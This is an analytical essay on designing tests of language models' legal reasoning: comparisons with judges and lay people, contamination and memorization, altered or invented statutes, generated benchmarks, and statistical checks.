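Klerman and Spamann varied the court, the locations and whether the facts invited sympathy for the injured person or the defendant. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect, unlike in the war crimes case. An earlier version of the paper (Klerman and Spamann 2021) reports that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to cap it.

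*Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports a result that resembles interference from remembered law. Judges who were supposed to apply the most-significant-relationship standard tended to reach the outcome that the place-of-accident rule would give. That rule is the older approach, and most American judges will have met it in law school. But a judge may also sincerely conclude that the place of the accident has the most significant relationship to the dispute, or choose it because it is the easiest fact to find. The experiment doesn't separate remembered law from these other reasons.

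Posner and his collaborators later gave this case to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the models applied the governing law consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made legal or factual errors.

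The comparison is clearer for Wyoming's rule than for South Dakota's standard. Wyoming's rule makes one fact decisive, so a judge who applies the other state's law has made a mistake. The comparison also counts departures from the expected answer as errors under South Dakota's standard, though the paper acknowledges that a judge who departs from it may be using the discretion the standard allows. A model that always gives the expected answer is consistent, but that alone doesn't show that it weighed the considerations well.

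The judges also worked under different conditions from the models. They had 50 minutes with materials from an unfamiliar area of law, no clerks, and no real parties affected by their decisions. The war crimes case included documents that the instructions described as too long to read in full. Judges might follow the law more closely in their own courts, where a higher court can reverse them, though the experiments can't show by how much.

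### Better rule application or missing judgement

Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-4o decided the war crimes case better or worse than the judges. Their argument for "worse" is that GPT-4o decided like the law students, who are generally less good at judging than experienced judges. The judges may therefore know something that GPT-4o and the students don't, such as when strict adherence to precedent would be unjust.

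This argument assumes that the qualities that make judges better also made them decide this case differently. Judges might be better because they run trials well, assess witnesses accurately or foresee how a ruling will affect later cases, and the experiment tested none of these abilities. They could have these strengths and still be more easily swayed by a defendant's regret.

The pattern of decisions in the war crimes case also fits the argument badly. Judges who thought a general should not go to prison for supplying an ally could have acquitted under either precedent, which would explain why the precedent had no visible effect. But that reasoning would apply equally to Vuković and Horvat, who had given the same help with the same knowledge. Regret may justify a shorter sentence, but the appeal was about guilt. By the doctrinal standard, treating the two defendants differently looks like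 an error, and GPT-4o did better by avoiding it.

The precedent is different because it was weak. The law would allow a judge who thought that *Šainović* had discussed specific direction unnecessarily to give that discussion less weight. GPT-4o's close adherence to precedent is therefore not clearly better than the judges' independence. It is also unclear whether the judges were exercising this kind of judgement, since each saw only one precedent.

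In the lecture, Posner said there is reason to expect formalism from language models because they learn from what he calls the "official story" of law, the reasons that judges publish, and not from the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions. This fits Spamann and Klöhn's finding that the judges' written reasons left out the defendant's traits. A model trained on such reasons would learn that precedents matter and that a defendant's later career does not. It might still be following a learned pattern of how opinions read, but that pattern would help it reach the outcome the law requires.

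None of these experiments shows whether a model can recognize when it should depart from the most obvious reading of the supplied law. Testing that would require cases in which legal doctrine itself calls for a departure, such as when a lower court has purported to overrule a higher one or a general fairness clause displaces a specific term. If a model handled these cases correctly and also ignored the defendant's traits, it would be hard to argue that its adherence to the law reflects a lack of judgement.

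Some researchers use judges' practice as the standard even where no one knows the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that models propose with the average sentence that judges chose. All the models were closer to this average than the judges were, which the researchers take as a sign that models can be more accurate.

However, the measure favours anyone who stays near the middle. Suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and nine years for the same crime. The average sentence is five years, and the judges deviate from it by a mean of 2.7 years. A model that proposes six years deviates by only one year and looks more accurate than the judges. But if the judge who chose nine years was the only one to notice an aggravating fact that the law makes decisive, the model has made the same mistake as the majority. Closeness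 to the average shows agreement with common practice, but it is evidence of accuracy only if the judges' errors roughly cancel out.

### The wording and purpose of a ban on shoes

The judge experiments mostly tested whether people follow the law. Answering that requires first deciding what it means to follow a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. In the example of an apartment that bans shoes to keep the floor clean, one visitor violates only the rule's wording, another only its purpose, a third both, and a fourth neither.

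| Visitor | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Wears dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Wears brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Is barefoot with filthy feet | No | Yes |
| Is barefoot with clean feet | No | No |

The first and last visitors are easy to judge, while the other two show how much weight someone gives to each consideration. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) revised and extended the earlier study that used this example. They asked 115 lay people and four models to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether people in such scenarios had broken the rule. The other rules prohibited dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and the shooting of wild animals.

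Half of the scenarios came from an experiment published in 2023, so the models' training data could have included both the scenarios and the human results. The researchers wrote the other half and kept them offline until the models' training ended. For example, an old scenario about a blind man's guide dog became a new one about a disabled man's service dog, and an unruly monkey became a squawking parrot. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B.

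Both wording and purpose affected the ratings of people and of all four models, on old and new scenarios alike. The new scenarios had no published answers to reproduce, so the models' agreement with people on them is evidence against recall of the published results.

Another result strengthens this evidence. Nunes and colleagues had predicted that people would treat the matched scenarios alike, but people gave slightly less weight to the wording in the new ones. Violating a rule's wording raised their ratings by 3.08 points in the old scenarios and 2.78 in the new. All four models shifted in the same direction. Because the researchers had not foreseen this difference, the models can't have learned it from earlier publications.

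The models' shift may have been larger than people's, though. The effect of wording on the models' ratings ranged from 3.08 to 4.2 points in the old scenarios and from 2.62 to 3.54 in the new ones. Recall of the old scenarios could have added to a difference that people also noticed. The new scenarios keep the structure of the old ones, so they don't rule out broader recall. A model that had learned how people treat guide dogs could apply the same pattern to service dogs.

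In a second experiment, the researchers tested newer, smaller models with different instructions and a reversed rating scale. Correlations between the models' average ratings and people's were at least 0.775, with a median of about 0.91. The new scenarios were already online by then, so this experiment tests robustness more than recall.

The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because the easy cases raise them a great deal. Suppose that breaking the wording adds 3 points to people's ratings and defeating the purpose adds 2. A model that based its ratings only on the wording would still correlate at 3/√(3² + 2²), or about 0.83, with people's average ratings. Purpose also affected the models' ratings separately from wording, under every set of instructions and on both versions of the scale, which is better evidence that models take it into account.

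Nunes and colleagues also looked for signs of recall by giving models an instruction about response time, which should affect only people. In the 2023 experiment, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to purpose, and people who had to wait 15 seconds gave more weight to wording. A model that produces a single number does the same amount of processing whatever the prompt says about time, so if its answers change as people's did, it may be reproducing the published result.

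The time limits did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro changed some of their answers in the same direction as people had, but Claude also gave purpose less weight under time pressure, whereas people had given it more. Among the newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 did not. Even the matches are not clear evidence that the models recalled the experiment, because the prompts told them they were participants in a study, and a model might have tried to answer as a hurried person would.

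### Why lay agreement is not legal agreement

Nunes and colleagues recruited their participants online from the general public. Their answers show how people ordinarily understand rules, which is useful because most people who must follow a rule are not lawyers. But a lawyer considering the barefoot visitor would also have to ask what kind of rule the ban is. If it were a criminal statute, the principle of legality would be a strong reason not to convict someone whose conduct fell outside its wording. A court interpreting a private agreement might give more weight to what the parties wanted to achieve.

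A model could therefore match lay people on all four visitors and still be wrong about the law in some settings, or disagree with them and be right. In the war crimes experiment, judges and elite law students responded to opposite features of the same case. This suggests that even people with legal education can be poor substitutes for judges, and untrained participants are unlikely to be better ones.

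The average rating can also hide disagreement. Repeated answers from one model to the same scenario had a standard deviation of 0.57 to 0.70 points, compared with 1.16 among people. A model that always gives the new shoes a 5 may match an average of 5 among people divided between 3 and 7. That division would matter to a lawyer advising on a close case.

### What tests without human participants can't show

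Among the model tests described so far, the war crimes appeal, the car accident and the scenarios about wording and purpose compare models with people who did the same task. Some others use human judgement as an answer key. Huang and colleagues, for example, used the provisions cited by Chinese courts as the correct answers. Such a key can show where a model differs from a court, but not how often a second judge would have differed from the first.

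Without human participants, it is hard to tell whether errors come from a weak model or an unclear question. If careful readers had made as many errors as GPT-3 on the smallest nonce statutes, the wording of the question would have been the cause. Similarly, for SARA+, if tax lawyers who did not know the original cases also did worse on the statements about amounts after the rules changed, the models' lower scores would be weaker evidence of contamination.

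Comparing lawyers with lay people could also help to identify interference, because lawyers know the majority rule on noncompete agreements and most lay people do not. Researchers could give both groups the majority, minority and hypothetical rules that Doyle and Tucker gave to models, and tell them to treat the supplied rule as the law. If both groups did worst on the minority rules, those rules would probably be harder to read or apply. If only the lawyers did, the law they remembered would be the more likely cause, and a model with the same pattern of errors would be making a mistake that lawyers also make.

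## How well these designs keep memorized answers out

Testing human participants can show whether a question is also hard for people, but not what text a model was trained on. How much that text can help the model depends on how the researchers produced the law in the test.

| Design | What recall could still supply | What changes besides novelty | What survives of real legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
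| Nonce statutes | The general form of definitions and logic exercises | Strange words, no purpose, few or no exceptions | Finding a provision and chaining definitions |
| Edited statutes | The original rule, and every outcome that the edit leaves alone | Difficulty, and possible mismatches between text and answer key | Close reading and calculation, but few new concepts if only numbers change |
| Hypothetical rules | The majority rule, and similar rules from other countries | Wording, complexity, and hints that the rule is not real | Applying one stated rule to facts |
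| Anonymized or altered precedents | A holding that the reasoning gives away without the case name | Coherence of the rewritten judgment | Reading judgments and weighing authority |
| Real amendments | The old rule, the new rule and commentary on both | Subject, date, and how much the model has read | Nearly everything, including the choice of version |

The designs that best prevent recall test the least of what lawyers do. A statute invented for the test leaves a model almost no outcomes to remember, but answering questions about it is closer to using an index than to advising a client. A test built on a real amendment preserves most of a lawyer's work, but the model may have read dozens of law-firm newsletters about that amendment.

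Some evidence suggests that the extra legal work matters. Huang and colleagues compared scores on their old-law cases with scores on three general reasoning benchmarks. The benchmarks had rank correlations of at least 0.83 with one another, but only 0.15 to 0.19 with the old-law scores. Nearly all the old-law scores were near the bottom of the scale, so noise could explain part of the mismatch. Even so, general reasoning scores seem a poor guide to whether a model will pick the right version of a statute.

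### Familiar structure under new words

An invented rule can have entirely new wording and still have the same structure as many rules in the model's training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this problem outside law in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. By that definition, a textbook exercise about a 30-day notice period is a semantic duplicate of a question about a fictional country that requires 45 days.

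Researchers searched the published training data of Olmo 3, covering all the later-stage data and 1% of the initial text. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from Codeforces. Developers usually filter out test items by looking for matching strings of text, but no single filter of this kind removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

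The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%, while training on texts that only resembled the problems left it at 65–69%. In a more realistic mixture, with four duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after clean training. But duplicates of logic-grid puzzles barely helped, and one kind of duplicate lowered accuracy.

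None of these experiments used legal questions, but they show how a model could do well on an invented statute it has never seen. Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the test is for. A law student who has done fifty notice problems will find the next one easier, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model can handle notice periods may not mind if the model has a similar advantage. That advantage matters more if the claim is that the model can apply any rule it receives.

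A researcher can check whether a model relies on the usual structure of legal rules by writing some rules that look familiar but lead to a different answer. Suppose a statute says that a tenant must give notice *no more than* 45 days before leaving. A tenant who gives 60 days' notice then fails to comply, although she would comply under almost any ordinary lease law. Made-up words alone would not expose a model that relies on the usual structure, because changing the words leaves the structure intact.

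### Rules that a model finds natural

Researchers increasingly use language models to write tests, and a model may write what it handles well. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Each model then translated all the passages into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked slightly higher on its own passages than on its rivals', by 0.09 to 0.24 places in a ranking of three. The advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places when the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations.

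The prompt asked for varied topics and styles, but each model kept reusing its own phrases. Choosing more diverse passages only partly reduced the bias. The effect should be weaker in English or Chinese, where models write more varied text. In law, content is perhaps a bigger worry than phrasing. A model asked to invent a rule on noncompete agreements might produce one close to what real courts apply, or one with exactly the exceptions it would predict.

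So far there is little sign in the legal tests that a model has an advantage on changes it made itself. GPT-5.2 made the changes for SARA+, but its tax calculations worsened about as much as those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With both rules and cases changed, Kordjamshidi and colleagues report a fall of 11 points for GPT-5.2, compared with 6 for GPT-5 and 16 for GPT-5.1.

Comparing a generated test with a human-written one is also an imperfect check. *Silencer* (2025), another study of this bias, found that some models did relatively badly on generated tests in general, and traced this to contamination that had inflated their scores on the human-written tests. A safer check is to have several models write items and see whether each does best on the ones it wrote.

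### What a rewritten document gives away

Real judgments often repeat facts, so an edit in one place can leave the old fact in another. Zhyrko, Verberne and Han (2026) faced this problem with British employment cases in *Time as Structure*. An employee usually has three months less one day from the dismissal to claim unfair dismissal, plus any pause for compulsory conciliation. The researchers changed the dismissal date in six appeal judgments, one of which they tested under two statutes, to see whether models noticed when a claim became late.

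An invented employee, Priya, lost her job on March 10, 2025, and filed her claim on June 12. Leaving conciliation aside, her deadline was June 9, so she was late. If the researcher moves the dismissal to March 14, the deadline becomes June 13 and the claim is in time. But the judgment may also mention a March 11 letter confirming the dismissal. In the edited text, that letter comes before the dismissal it confirms, and a reader could reasonably trust either date.

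In their first attempt, Zhyrko and colleagues changed only the dismissal date, which produced contradictions of this kind. A system they built to abstain when dates conflict did so on many of these texts. The language models that answered directly gave a verdict every time without mentioning the problem. Neither result is much evidence about legal ability, since the texts were contradictory.

They fixed this by shifting every date before the first conciliation date, or before the filing of the claim if there was no conciliation, by the same number of days and leaving later dates unchanged. The program rewrites full dates and fragments such as a month and year, then rejects any text that still contains a reference to the old date. It flags bare years instead of changing them, because many belong to case citations. After this repair, direct accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.6% for a small Gemma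 model and from 58.8% to 60.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A careless edit can thus lower a model's accuracy by several points without any interference from memory.

The repaired set has 61 versions of each case, from 30 days before the point where the verdict changes to 30 days after it. A system that followed the statute would change its verdict once per case, or seven times in all. Gemma changed its verdict 68 times and Llama 117 times. Unstable reading or arithmetic explains this better than recall of the original verdict, because a model that simply repeated that verdict would never change it.

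Zhyrko and colleagues deleted every sentence that stated the deadline or the conclusion, but they could not remove the identity of the appellant. People appeal decisions they have lost, so this is a clue to the first verdict. On one of the unedited cases, two models calculated that the claim was late and then deferred to what the judgment seemed to imply. All six judgments were newer than the models' training data, so the old outcome had leaked through the document itself, which a check for contamination would not detect.

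### Published tests and tests made on demand

Even a test that no model has seen can end up in training data after it is published. Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's training data. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data and reported ZebraLogic scores, and they have since fixed the error. SARA+ is also public, so the next generation of models may have trained on its altered rules, which no model had seen in 2026.

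A program that writes new cases can delay this. Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built one for American bankruptcy law in *OpenExempt*. People who file for bankruptcy may keep certain property from their creditors. One exemption, for instance, covers up to $4,450 in a motor vehicle. States have their own lists of exemptions, and some don't let filers use the federal list. Which state's law applies depends on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing.

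Legal experts coded the federal exemptions and those of Arizona, Illinois, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They also labelled more than 500 possessions with the exemptions that could cover them. The program draws a household, its possessions and its history of moves, and describes them in sentences that a legal professional has screened. A solver then searches for the lawful assignment of exemptions that protects the most property. This is hard because several possessions may count toward the same dollar limit.

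The published benchmark has 9,765 items, and the researchers tested 13 models on it. They scored answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and extra answers. On the full task of choosing the best exemptions, o3 had the highest score on the basic items, 0.944, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest on the advanced items, 0.518. No model exceeded 0.63 on any of the five tasks at the advanced level.

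Because the program can vary one thing at a time, the results also show where models fail. Reasoning models were nearly perfect when the debtor had lived in one place and slightly worse with two. Adding a fourth residence lowered each one's score by at least 0.145. Adding possessions barely lowered the best models' scores. GPT-5's score fell by only 0.034 when the number of possessions rose from two to eight. Irrelevant details, such as a 28-day stay in another state for a boating course, barely affected the strongest models' scores on the easier tasks but lowered them on the full task.

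Novel cases make outcomes hard to recall, but the rules are still mostly real law. A model may remember a state's exemption limits, and OpenExempt does not show whether the model reads them from the prompt. To test this, a researcher could change a limit from $4,450 to $6,000 in both the statute and the code, keep the same household, and use the solver to find the cases in which the outcome changes.

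On-demand generation still draws its sentences and tasks from a fixed stock, and a developer could train a model on thousands of generated households. The MuSR experiment suggests that such training might raise scores on new households without improving legal reasoning elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related control test on which the model scores well above chance. If a model improved on bankruptcy exemptions but not on, say, inheritance shares, the gain would probably be narrow.

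### Controls for other explanations

A model may do worse on altered law because it recalls the old law, the new text is harder, it misinterprets the question, or the answer key is wrong. A sound test needs controls that separate these causes.

The first step is to match the items for difficulty. Cases generated by a program help because the researcher can hold the number of residences and possessions fixed. People who don't know the original law can then check the match by trying both versions. As in the lease example, the test also needs cases whose outcome changes, in both directions, and cases whose outcome stays the same.

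Running the questions without the rule text takes little work and is often informative. Under an invented statute, the model should then do no better than guessing. If it does better, the answer can be inferred from the facts alone. Under an altered statute, a score below guessing on the outcome-changing cases suggests that the model has memorized the original rule. For example, a model that calls the 40-day notice valid without the text has probably memorized the 30-day rule, which the altered text contradicts.

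The researcher should also try several wordings of each rule and question. If paraphrasing the original rule lowers a model's score by eight points, an eight-point drop after the rule is altered is weak evidence that the model relied on memorized answers.

Lawyers should answer the items independently before they see the answer key. Checking how the key was compiled is a weaker safeguard. For the Civil Code test, two legally trained team members checked about 1% of the processed judgments for extraction errors. This kind of check can catch a miscopied citation but not a court's mistake about which version of the Code applied.

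Finally, some test questions should stay private. Sending a question to a commercial model also sends it to the developer, so privacy requires either an agreement that the developer won't train on the questions or a new set for each round of testing.

### A paired comparison on 100 items

Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 cases in which altering the law changes the correct outcome. The model decides each case twice, once under the original law and once under the altered law.

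| | Right under altered law | Wrong under altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Right under original law | 70 | 15 |
| Wrong under original law | 5 | 10 |

The model scores 85% under the original law and 75% under the altered law on the same 100 cases. It was right both times or wrong both times on 80 of them, so only the other 20 help show which law is harder for it. If the scores had come from two separate sets of cases, the 10-point difference would have had a margin of error of 11 points and could have been chance.

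If the alteration made no difference, each of those 20 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

2 × P(at least 15 heads in 20 tosses) = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.041

This is the exact McNemar test. The model does worse under the altered law, and the difference is barely significant at the usual 5% level. The size of the loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 18.5 points.

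To find out why the model does worse with the altered text, the researcher also needs cases whose outcome the alteration does not change. Suppose that on 100 such cases, the model gets 6 right only with the original text and 5 right only with the altered text, a loss of one point. The loss due to the change of outcome is then about 9 points, but its margin of error is nearly 11 points because both comparisons contribute noise. At these rates, the researcher would need about 290 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most legal tests with altered or hypothetical rules are far smaller.

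The coin-toss calculation also assumes that the items are independent. The 427 items in the employment test are seven cases in 61 versions each, and a system that picks the wrong date for a case usually does so in most of its versions. Zhyrko and colleagues therefore treat the case as the unit of analysis and report no significance test on the item counts. The same caution applies if the 100 items are ten stories about tenants, each repeated with ten different numbers.

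### An early attempt at a single score

Researchers have also tried to express memorization as one number. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver has to work out from people's statements who is which. A program generated the puzzles and changed them slightly, for instance by replacing one statement so that the solution was different. The score is

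memorization = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. In the example with 100 legal items, accuracy is 0.85 and consistency is 70/85, so the score is 0.15. It equals the share of all items that the model got right only in the original version.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on these puzzles. The scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, a sign that the models had partly memorized the answers. But the models also got better at new puzzles, including puzzles with a different number of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none.

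In Llama 3 8B, consistency improved during training while the memorization score rose. This follows from the formula, which multiplies the share of puzzles the model solves by the share of those it fails after a change. A model that solves 40% of the puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change scores 0.32. If it later solves all of them and fails half after a change, it scores 0.50, although it has become more accurate and more consistent.

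A model can also be inconsistent without having memorized anything. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions has an accuracy and a consistency of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.25. A model that understands every rule but makes random errors on 15% of questions would score about 0.13. In the legal example, the formula counts the 15 items that went from right to wrong but ignores the 5 that went from wrong to right, even though those 5 are the best available evidence of how common random errors are. The score would also rise if the altered version were harder.

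When the researchers swapped the roles in the puzzles so that knights always lied, the trained models got almost none right, and Llama 3 8B scored about 0.8. The researchers suggest that models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. If so, the errors came from the word's usual meaning rather than from a remembered solution. An altered statute that gave "tenant" an unusual definition could cause the same kind of error.

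### Whether clean rules leave out the law

A lawyer might object that these precautions produce tests of formal deduction. Invented rules usually avoid vague words such as "reasonable" because researchers need each question to have a definite answer. Servantez and colleagues left out exemptions that depend on whether property is "reasonably necessary", and they accept that their tasks don't reflect the ambiguity common in legal practice.

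The objection is right about high scores, since a model that assigns exemptions perfectly might still judge poorly what a family reasonably needs. It has less force against low scores, because a model that can't apply a dollar limit correctly isn't ready to argue about necessity. The rules in OpenExempt are exact, and the 13 models still did badly on the advanced items, though newer models may do better.

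Researchers can also test models on vague terms if lawyers agree on the answer. Suppose an invented statute lets buyers return goods within a "reasonable time", which courts must judge by how quickly the goods lose value. A buyer returns a machine after five weeks, when the season for using it has ended and its price has collapsed. Most lawyers would presumably call that too late. The researcher then changes the statute so that courts must judge by how long a buyer needs to inspect the goods, and the facts state that properly inspecting this machine takes five weeks. The return is now in time, even though the statute still uses the vague term "reasonable".

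A small panel of lawyers can agree by chance on an item that divides the profession. If ten lawyers answer each item and the researcher keeps those on which at least nine agree, an item that divides the profession 70 to 30 has about a 15% chance of being kept. Asking a second group of lawyers about the kept items would catch many of these.

This method can't cover cases on which lawyers disagree. One of the British employment cases depended on when a continuing course of conduct had ended. All the models that Zhyrko and colleagues tested chose a date 206 days away from the tribunal's. The appeal court said the tribunal's view was clearly open to it, which leaves room for a different one. The models would be wrong under an answer key, but a panel of lawyers might be divided. Grading the argument makes more sense than grading the verdict in such cases.

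Vague terms, like a rule's purpose, also let a model rely on memory, because its training data includes many of the decisions that taught lawyers what "reasonable" means. A test of vague law can therefore show whether a model changes its answer when the statute changes what counts, but not how it would judge reasonableness if it had never been trained on cases.
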